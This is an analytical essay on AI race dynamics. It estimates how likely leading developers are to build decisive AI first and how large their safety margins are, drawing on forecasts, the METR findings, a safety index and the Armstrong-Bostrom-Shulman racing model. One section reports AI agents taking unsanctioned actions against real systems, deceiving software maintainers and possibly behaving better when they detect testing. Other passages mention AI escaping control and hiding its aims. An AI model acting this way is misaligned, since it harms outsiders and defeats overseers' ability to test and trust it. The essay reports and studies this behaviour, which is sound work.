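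Some people expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds a better one, and progress accelerates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of them gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

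If that is right, a small lead could become a large one. Suppose the leader reaches this point six months before its nearest rival and then works at ten times the old pace. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made five years of progress. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that diminishing returns to chips and data might not prevent this, because better algorithms could keep the process going unless they had diminishing returns too.

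The lead still lasts only six months, however, and the rival may then go through the same burst. The first system is decisive only if its owner uses that time to do something with lasting effects. People disagree about whether it could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others' view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But it warns that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Arguments from existing weapons and defences are more convincing for systems a little beyond today's than for anything far above human ability.

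*Against racing to AGI* also argues, in response to those who expect an intelligence explosion, that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading AI, and that faster, less cautious development makes this less likely. This is a good reason for a government not to race, because it could build the leading AI first and gain nothing. But it is not an argument against winner-only risk, because an AI that has escaped control and is strong enough to take over the world is about as decisive as a system can be, and would stop other developers from ever building theirs.

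Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also questions whether the prize is worth winning. She compares AI developers to cities that are each trying to pull a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or enemy agents, and a city can't tell which from how fast the others are pulling.

She disputes the inference that because everybody is racing, racing must be in their interest. People use it to justify moving fast even when this greatly harms others, and to give up on persuading their competitors to slow down. Both uses require that going fast actually be in the racers' interest, and the racers could be mistaken about that. Likewise, the companies' hurry is evidence of what they believe, or of what they can sell, but not evidence that the first system will be decisive.

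The image fits both ways of adding up risk. Only the first horse matters if the agents inside it can capture every other city, but each horse is a separate danger if its agents can capture only the city that let them in.

### Racing through a minefield

A first system could also matter because its developer uses it to protect people from later ones. Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) illustrates any-developer risk with a race in which every runner hopes to be ahead, anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine, and a single mine can endanger them all. He did not conclude that careful developers should stay out, because the incautious would then probably end up with the most powerful systems. He hoped the cautious could "contain" the incautious at every stage, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe.

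Safe and powerful AI could help protect against a careless rival's system without taking over anything. It could find and repair security holes before a dangerous system exploited them. A misaligned AI would also have more trouble making money or gaining allies in a world full of equally capable, safe systems. These defences wouldn't stop the rival from building its system, but they might reduce the harm it did when it failed.

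If the careful developer is the only one that would protect others, its being first can reduce total risk by more than its safety margin. In the earlier example with one rival, suppose that the careful developer's system always prevents a later catastrophe if it comes first and is safe, and that the rival's never does. Total risk is then 15% if the careful developer is first and 40.5% if the rival is. That difference of 25.5 points exceeds the safety margin of 15. If the rival is first, the world faces the risk from both systems. If the careful developer is first, only its own 15% risk remains, because in the 85% of futures where its system is safe, it removes the rival's 30% risk, and 85% of 30 is 25.5. If its protection works only 40% of the time, the difference is 10.2 points, which is less than the margin.

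This is the best case for a careful developer that wants to lead, and it depends on three conditions. The developer has to know that its own system is safe, even though a misaligned system might have learned to hide its aims. It has to deploy defences widely before the next system arrives, possibly within months. And those defences have to work against a system at least as capable as its own, since the rival will have had longer to build it.

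The case also changes what "first" means, because Karnofsky wrote about cautious actors collectively, and they need to be ahead of the incautious ones. If two careful companies are in front and a careless one is a year behind, either careful company gains little by overtaking the other, and the one in second place could still contribute to the defence. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that careful developers as a group have strong defences in place before any careless one has a dangerous system.

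Stopping a careless developer is harder than defending against it. Karnofsky hoped that companies which would all prefer to go slowly could strike a deal, and that states could monitor dangerous projects and in dire cases shut them down, by force if necessary. A company cannot lawfully use such force on its own. If it had an AI powerful enough to do so anyway, it would hold the kind of advantage that many people fear any company having, however careful. In practice, governments have the power to restrain later builders, and they can act whether or not the company they favour is ahead.

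A deal now looks less likely, even by Karnofsky's own account. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin he strongly rejected the common view that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If some competitors don't want to slow down, a careful leader can't get them to stop just by offering to stop too.

### A head start on the rules

The LessWrong commenter had defended a more modest claim, that the first developer would have an early say in how AGI is used and what rules apply to it. In the table's terms, the rival would still build its system, but under rules that made a catastrophe less likely.

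This requires neither world domination nor an intelligence explosion, which makes it easier to believe than the stronger claims. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that democracies legislate slowly, ideally after long public deliberation, and that institutions and cultures also adapt slowly to new technology. It adds that a race encourages secrecy, which keeps the public from learning what it would need to know. A company that reached AGI four months ahead of its rivals, after a hard race, could show governments what the technology does and how it had tried to make it safe, but a law would be unlikely to pass before the next system arrived.

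## How can a developer's chance of being first be estimated?

The 25% chance of being first in the earlier examples was made up. No such race has ever finished, so nobody can estimate the real chance by counting past winners. People instead ask forecasters or infer it from observable things such as how good each company's models are, how large the gaps between companies are, how often the order changes and how much money each company has. For Anthropic, estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about one in eight to about two in three.

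### Shares of the total

The simplest method is the contest formula of Jensen and colleagues, in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' combined performance.

Recent test scores can be used in the formula. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an index. In mid-November 2026, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The scores add up to 182, so the formula gives Anthropic a 36% chance of being first, Google 33% and OpenAI 31%.

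Index points do not measure amounts of performance. A model that scores 60 is not twice as capable as one that scores 30 in any sense that matters to a race. If every five points instead represented a doubling of whatever determines who wins, the same three scores would give Anthropic 55%, Google 27% and OpenAI 18%. Nobody knows the right conversion, and the formula does not supply one, so test scores alone can support almost any shares that keep the developers in the same order.

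A related method gives each developer a monthly chance of reaching dangerous capability. If one company's rate is 4% a month and two rivals have 3% each, the first company is first 4 times in 10. The method can easily include small laboratories or a government project by giving each a rate of a fraction of a percent. But the rates are guesses, and the method assumes that a developer's chance next month doesn't depend on the progress it has already made. A company one training run away from the goal therefore keeps the same rate unless somebody raises it by hand.

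Defenders of a careful developer who use the arrival-rate method to argue that it has a high chance of being first also concede that its work brings forward the expected arrival of the decisive system. With a combined rate of 10% a month, the expected wait is 10 months. Without the company whose rate is 4%, it is nearly 17 months.

### The lead and the uncertainty around it

Another method starts from how far ahead a developer is. Suppose a company expects to reach dangerous capability two months before its only serious rival. Both dates are uncertain, and the gap between them might turn out larger, smaller or the other way round. If the gap follows a bell curve, then

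*q* = Φ(lead ÷ σ)

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two finishing dates, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With a σ of six months, a two-month lead gives the company a 63% chance of being first. With a σ of two months, it gives 84%.

A second rival, also two months behind, lowers these figures a good deal. The last column below applies if the three dates vary independently and by equal amounts.

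| σ of the difference in finishing dates | Chance of being first against one rival | Against two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 84% | 75% |
| 6 months | 63% | 47% |
| 12 months | 57% | 40% |

Without any lead, the company would have a 50% chance of being first against one rival and 33% against two. So a two-month lead raises that chance a lot if the finish is close and predictable, and not much otherwise.

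People often overestimate σ because they are very unsure when advanced AI will arrive. Most of that uncertainty is shared by all developers, since their dates all slip if the technology turns out to be harder than expected. Someone can therefore be very unsure when AGI will arrive and still have a fairly firm view of who will build it first. For example, if each company's date has a standard deviation of 12 months and the two dates are uncorrelated, σ is 17 months and the company with the two-month lead has only a 55% chance of being first. With a correlation of 0.9, σ falls to about 5 months and the chance rises to about 65%.

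Roussel and colleagues use a similar comparison in their model of two racing states. The frontrunner's chance of winning depends on how uncertain the technology is and on the capability gap between the states, which represents computing power, research progress and national income. When uncertainty is low, the result is nearly settled in advance, which makes the frontrunner confident and the laggard desperate. When uncertainty is moderate, neither state can count on winning, and pausing becomes rational in more cases.

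The method's weak point is that it depends on the lead when the decisive system is finished, which may be years away. Observers have only a rough idea of the lead today.

### How long leads have lasted

Past AI rankings give some idea of how well a lead today predicts a lead later. The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Its top place changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

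If a leader's risk of being overtaken were the same every week, that median would mean a 28% chance of leading for three months without a break and an 8% chance of leading for six. The chance of leading on some later date is higher, because a company can lose first place and win it back. For a date a year or more away, that chance should depend mainly on how often the company tends to lead, and hardly at all on whether it leads this week.

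Some of this turnover comes from staggered release dates. Three equally strong companies, each releasing a better model every five months at staggered dates, would trade first place about every seven weeks. The record therefore fits a race between evenly matched companies quite well. It would also fit a race with a clear leader that released its models late, because a ranking of released models can't distinguish the two cases.

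The lead in months also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If progress doubles in speed, a gap in test scores that once took four months to close takes two.

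A different kind of evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Their lag is the time before the best of them matches the best closed model. If the lag is three months, a leading company has about three months before anyone with enough hardware can use something equally good. The lag therefore limits how long a developer can be the only one with a capability. It is a poor guide to who will have the capability first, because a follower may keep up by imitating the leader, and imitation cannot put it ahead. The five models that thezvi names near the top of the November ranking all come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. Many developers can therefore be close behind while only a few have a real chance of being first.

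### Money, computing power and people

Since rankings change so quickly, an estimate could instead use the resources that produce them. A company with more capital can buy more chips and hire more researchers, and these advantages should last longer than seven weeks.

In 2024 a commenter on LessWrong put the chance that Anthropic would directly cause an existential catastrophe at perhaps 2–5%, partly because they doubted it would stay in the lead. Its models were around the frontier, but it had less capital than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the commenter thought it would do best if dangerous AI came very soon. They also thought that if Anthropic became able to set off an intelligence explosion, it would more likely than not pause long enough for other laboratories to pass it.

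The 2–5% estimate combines the chance that Anthropic builds a dangerous system with the chance that it fails to make that system safe, because a company can directly cause the catastrophe only if both happen. If Anthropic's risk of causing the catastrophe if it were first were the hypothetical 15% from the earlier examples, the estimate would imply that it has roughly a 13–33% chance of being first.

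One reply said that this underrated the number and concentration of excellent researchers at Anthropic, who also weren't slowed down by the bureaucracy of a large corporation and felt they shared the company's aims. The reply added that Nvidia was probably limiting how many chips the biggest laboratories could buy, to keep competition alive, and that good models would help produce better training data, which would lead to better models and eventually money.

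The reply has held up better. In November 2026 Anthropic had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had put OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. A shortage of capital in one year is weak evidence about the next, because investors and customers bring money to whoever has good models. The commenter missed this by treating capital as something a company either has or lacks.

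The commenter's original forecast was partly right. They doubted that Anthropic would stay in the lead, and no company did, as first place changed hands every few weeks. Their point about pausing has not been tested. A company that really would stop at the threshold is less likely to be first than you would expect from its models, and it should use that lower probability when estimating how much good it does.

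Computing power is more directly linked to capability than money is, but capability does not rise in proportion to it. If the exponent β in the performance formula of Jensen and colleagues were one half, a company with twice its rival's computing power would have 59% of their combined performance, despite having 67% of the computing power. A one-time jump in capability from a large purchase of computing power can also look like a trend. Todd thought Anthropic's Mythos model might mark the start of an acceleration, but warned that the jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain.

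### Models that outsiders cannot see

Companies use their best models internally before they sell them, and never sell some models at all. Public rankings therefore lag behind the real order by an amount that differs between companies.

The most detailed outside look at one company's unreleased models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published the results on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and that it interviewed Anthropic staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate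 very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) According to thezvi, one could still argue from released models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument no longer works when unreleased internal models are included.

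The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives training dates for three of these models. Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. So the company was using several generations of models that did not appear on any leaderboard.

METR studied only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show who is ahead. OpenAI and Google may have equally good or better models in reserve. Suppose an observer uses public rankings to estimate that a company is two months ahead of its only rival, with a standard deviation of six months, and so gives the company a 63% chance of being first. If the rival is actually two months ahead because of a model it hasn't released, the company's chance is 37%. A four-month error is plausible when companies keep models to themselves for that long.

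Company statements are not a reliable substitute for access. KSL reports that METR also reviewed a public risk report Anthropic issued in August, along with a private version, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's own report has gaps because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

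Even with full access, the measurement has limits. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look faster than they were. The measurement might also have underestimated the acceleration, if automating more research tasks speeds progress up again.

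### Does a lead grow by itself?

METR's findings also matter because, if a company's AI helps it build the next model, whoever is ahead might pull further ahead. A small lead today would then be a much better predictor of who will be first. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round of this loop also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next.

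METR found signs that the loop had begun. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with much uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

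How much this helps the leader depends on who else speeds up and when. For example, a company might be two months ahead of one rival, with a σ of six months, when AI doubles the pace of research.

If both companies double their pace on the same day, the two-month lead shrinks to one month, because the rival now closes the same gap in half the time. The uncertainty also halves, since it mostly concerns how much work remains, so the leader's chance stays at 63%.

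If each company doubles its pace when its models reach a certain level, and the rival reaches that level two months after the leader, the lead stays at two months but σ falls to three months. The leader's chance of being first then rises to 75%. Another such doubling would leave the lead at two months and raise the chance to 91%.

If only the leader speeds up, the gap widens quickly. After a year, the leader has done work that would have taken two years at the old pace, while the rival has done one year's work and is 14 months behind. The rival would then have very little chance of being first unless the leader stopped.

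The evidence does not favour the last pattern. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026, estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This was an outsider's estimate of engineering speed only, made before METR's investigation, so it doesn't rule out a gap since then.

A lead also has to stay secret to compound. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, Anthropic knows something useful that its rivals don't know but could use. That is evidence of a real lead, but also a reason to doubt that it will last, because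 staff move between companies and secrets are hard to keep.

Evidence about individual workers is much less useful for judging a lead. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A rival's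 employees might report similar gains, so none of these figures can show who is ahead.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasting sites try to combine all such evidence into one number. Readers need to check how a question defines "first" before using its number.

Some forecasting questions depend on what a company says about itself. Solflare's prediction market *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives a 64% chance before 2029 and 73% before 2031. Only an official announcement that explicitly claims AGI counts, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not. A company that is readier to claim AGI could therefore count as first even if a quieter one had the better system. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* had similar criteria and resolved "No".

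Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) comes closer to the question here. It opened in August 2025 and runs until the end of 2075. At first, 61 forecasters made Alphabet, Google's parent company, the favourite. By June 2026 it had 78 forecasters, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI for second place.

In the play-money market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, people bet on which developer will first show human-level AGI to the public. If nobody has by 2030, the market resolves in favour of whoever has made the most progress. OpenAI, counted together with Microsoft, was the favourite in both April and November 2025. The Information, a technology news site, meanwhile found two markets on the play-money site Manifold that favoured Google DeepMind to *develop* AGI first. The results may differ because different people were betting, but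 they are also consistent with each other if OpenAI is more willing than Google to reveal what it has built.

The narrowest question is Polymarket's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

| What counts as being first | Date of forecast | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
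|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing AGI, at any time until the end of 2075 | 2025 | 18.2% | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| The same | June 2026 | 26.4% | 33.1% | 21.6% |
| Revealing human-level AGI, or most progress by 2030 | April 2025 | 16% | 20% | 31% |
| The same | November 2025 | 12% | 24% | 29% |
| Reaching 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026 | May 2026 | 34% | 11% | 2.8% |

In the last row, traders gave a 57% chance that no company would reach the score in 2026. If some company does, Anthropic's chance of being first was about two thirds. A month later, Metaculus forecasters gave Anthropic a 26% chance of being first to AGI. The leaderboard question favours whichever company is ahead now, while the AGI question covers half a century, during which the lead can change many times.

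There are reasons not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. The markets are small; traders had staked only about $54,000 on the leaderboard question. Forecasters have no track record on who builds AGI first, because that question has never resolved. Their record on easier questions is mixed. In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that forecasters overestimated the best score on a well-known coding test, with a median forecast of 88% against an actual 81%, and underestimated the best score on a test of hacking skills.

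Forecasters may also use "AGI" to mean something milder than a system that could settle whether a catastrophe happens. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%. This is only weak evidence of what they mean by AGI, since nobody would be around to reward a correct prediction of extinction. They also gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to a for-profit corporation. Company rankings ignore the chance that a government or non-profit will be first.

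### A range for a leading developer

For one of the three leading companies, an estimated 20% to 40% chance of being first is defensible. Here, "first" means being the first to have AGI, released or not, within the next several years.

The June 2026 forecasts gave developers outside the top three a combined chance of about 19%. If the top three are level, each has about a 27% chance. If one is two months ahead of the other two and σ is six months, the leader has about 38% and the others about 21% each. The Metaculus values for the three companies, from 22% to 33%, fall within that range of 21% to 38%. Anthropic's first place in the November rankings and its faster research are reasons to put its chance in the upper half of the range, but METR could not compare it with its rivals, which is a reason not to go much higher.

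The definition of "first" accounts for about half of the disagreement between published figures. Estimates for Anthropic run from 12% for revealing human-level AGI to about 67% for topping the leaderboard, a spread of 55 points. Some of that spread reflects Anthropic's gains in the months between the two forecasts, which were about 8 points on Metaculus. The range of 20–40% accounts for another 20 points, which would remain even if everyone agreed on what they were predicting. The other 27 or so come mainly from what the questions count as being first and how soon it has to happen.

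A company's current lead matters most if the decisive system is near. Thezvi writes that many people moved their forecasts much closer after METR's report, and that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Thezvi takes that possibility seriously but thinks people have updated too far, and advises them to be ready for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. If Kokotajlo is right, there is little time for the order to change, and a company that is two months ahead could have a 60% or higher chance of being first. If the decisive system is a decade away, even 20% may be too high for that company, because it could lose its lead by then.

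Under winner-only risk, if a careful developer has the hypothetical safety margin of 15 points and a 20–40% chance of being first, its participation in the race would reduce risk by 3 to 6 points.

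## How large is the safety margin, and does it survive competition?

The estimate of 3 to 6 points assumes the hypothetical safety margin of 15 points. Nobody knows the two probabilities of catastrophe needed to calculate a real margin. But people can compare the companies' safety practices and count how often their models misbehave.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a widely reported comparison of AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came mostly from public documents and partly from a survey that five of the companies answered.

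Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, with an A worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. Each expert graded the domains they knew best, judged companies against fixed standards instead of against each other, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
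|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six domains. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. These results independently support calling Anthropic the careful developer, at least on paper.

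Anthropic scored 2.33 points above Mistral, the French company in last place, but only 0.38 above OpenAI. The smaller gap is the relevant one because OpenAI is much more likely than Mistral to be the developer Anthropic displaces. Half a year earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same overall letter grade.

The index provides no way to convert a gap in grades into a gap in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose OpenAI's risk would be 30% if it were first. If each full grade point cut the risk by a tenth, Anthropic's lead of 0.38 grade points would lower it by about 1 percentage point. If each grade point halved the risk, the lead would lower it by about 7 points. The 15-point gap in the running example would require each grade point to cut the risk to about a sixth of its previous level.

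The overall grade also includes many indicators that have little to do with catastrophe, such as watermarks on AI output, user privacy, and whether a company answered the institute's survey. Existential safety, the domain most relevant to this question, makes up a sixth of the overall score. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in this domain, and the reviewers judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

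The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely reveal this, and it may undervalue a good safety culture because culture is hard to document. Mistral, which makes open-weight models, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models (NDTV carried the story as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). This objection has some force if the grades are supposed to describe how well a company follows its own philosophy, but less for judging a safety margin, since a company can't withdraw a dangerous model after people have downloaded it.

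The margin also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the grades. A careful developer can't remove more risk than the displaced developer would have caused. If the displaced developer's risk is 10%, close to the lower bound that Hubinger gave for AI killing everyone within a decade, a perfectly safe competitor has a margin of 10 percentage points, and a competitor with half the risk has a margin of 5. A 15-point margin therefore requires that the displaced developer be very dangerous and that the careful developer know how to avoid much of that danger. The D+ is a reason to doubt the second condition.

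### When agents left the test

The institute stopped collecting evidence shortly before a run of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) interfered with outside computer systems without authorisation. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two outside testers had found new cases involving both companies' most advanced models, and that some of the attempts had succeeded.

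The testers included the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is especially useful because it gives the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. AISI set seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with 122 runs in total. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a real software project and deceive the people responsible for it. They rejected its changes, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

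On this count, the company with the best safety grade did much worse than its closest rival. Mythos 5 had more runs, but that explains little of the difference.

| | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 3% | 0% |

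If the runs had been independent and the two leading models equally prone to such behaviour, a gap of 9 to 1 or larger would have occurred by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and materials in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI also traced most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 78 runs, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance is higher than 2%.

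The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

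Some of Anthropic's own tests went wrong in a different way. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation. A count of such incidents reflects mistakes by the people who set up the tests as well as the models' behavior.

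Rates also change from one model to the next. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. That drop of about 50 points within one company's models is larger than the 18-point gap between the two companies' models in AISI's test. The tests differed, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but a ranking of companies based on one pair of models could easily reverse within months.

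Even the improvement is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models could tell they were being tested. If the second is right, the drop from 80% to 30% might show very little about what the model would do outside a test.

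The incidents show that models from a company with relatively good practices can deceive people and attack outside systems without being told to, and that testers and developers can miss this at first. They can't show which company would be the safer builder of the decisive system, because a company that invites more testing and discloses more will have more incidents on record, and a more capable model may find more ways to misbehave than a weaker one whose developer took less care.

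The grades and incidents are better evidence of a safety margin over the weakest companies than of one between the leading companies. If Anthropic would be displacing OpenAI, a margin of a few points is easier to defend than one of 15, and the margin could plausibly be zero.

### A race where safety slows you down

All this evidence comes from companies that are not yet about to build the decisive system. A developer's margin might shrink when it is about to build that system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of how this could happen.

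In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so this is a model of winner-only risk.

The rest depends on three settings. The first is the number of teams, *n*. The second is enmity, *e*, Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The third is μ (mu), the largest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, differences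 in capability usually matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1 race in *n* anyway, and in those races it has now made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

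*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks. More enmity also means less safety, because winning matters more.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also its chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). It stops trying to overtake when the two are equal, which happens when

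*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

The leader can choose complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, *e*. If its lead is 0.1 and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

In a third case, between the other two, each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for all three cases, with μ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
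|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages depend far too much on the settings to serve as forecasts, but the direction in which risk changes is informative. Risk rises with enmity in every case. It also usually rises with the number of teams, as in the University of Chicago model. The exception is the middle case when capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks there, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

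Surprisingly, the race is always least dangerous when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that can see a rival just behind it has more reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race than a team that doesn't know where it stands. But if teams already know their own capabilities, telling them about their rivals' can reduce the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.3 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 74% when each team knows only its own capability and 48% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

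A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh gives another reason to doubt that secrecy is safer. As Gan summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same danger of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Each firm has to keep trusting that the other is holding back, whereas in the older model each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies are between full secrecy and full openness, because they know each other's released AI systems well but their unreleased ones poorly.

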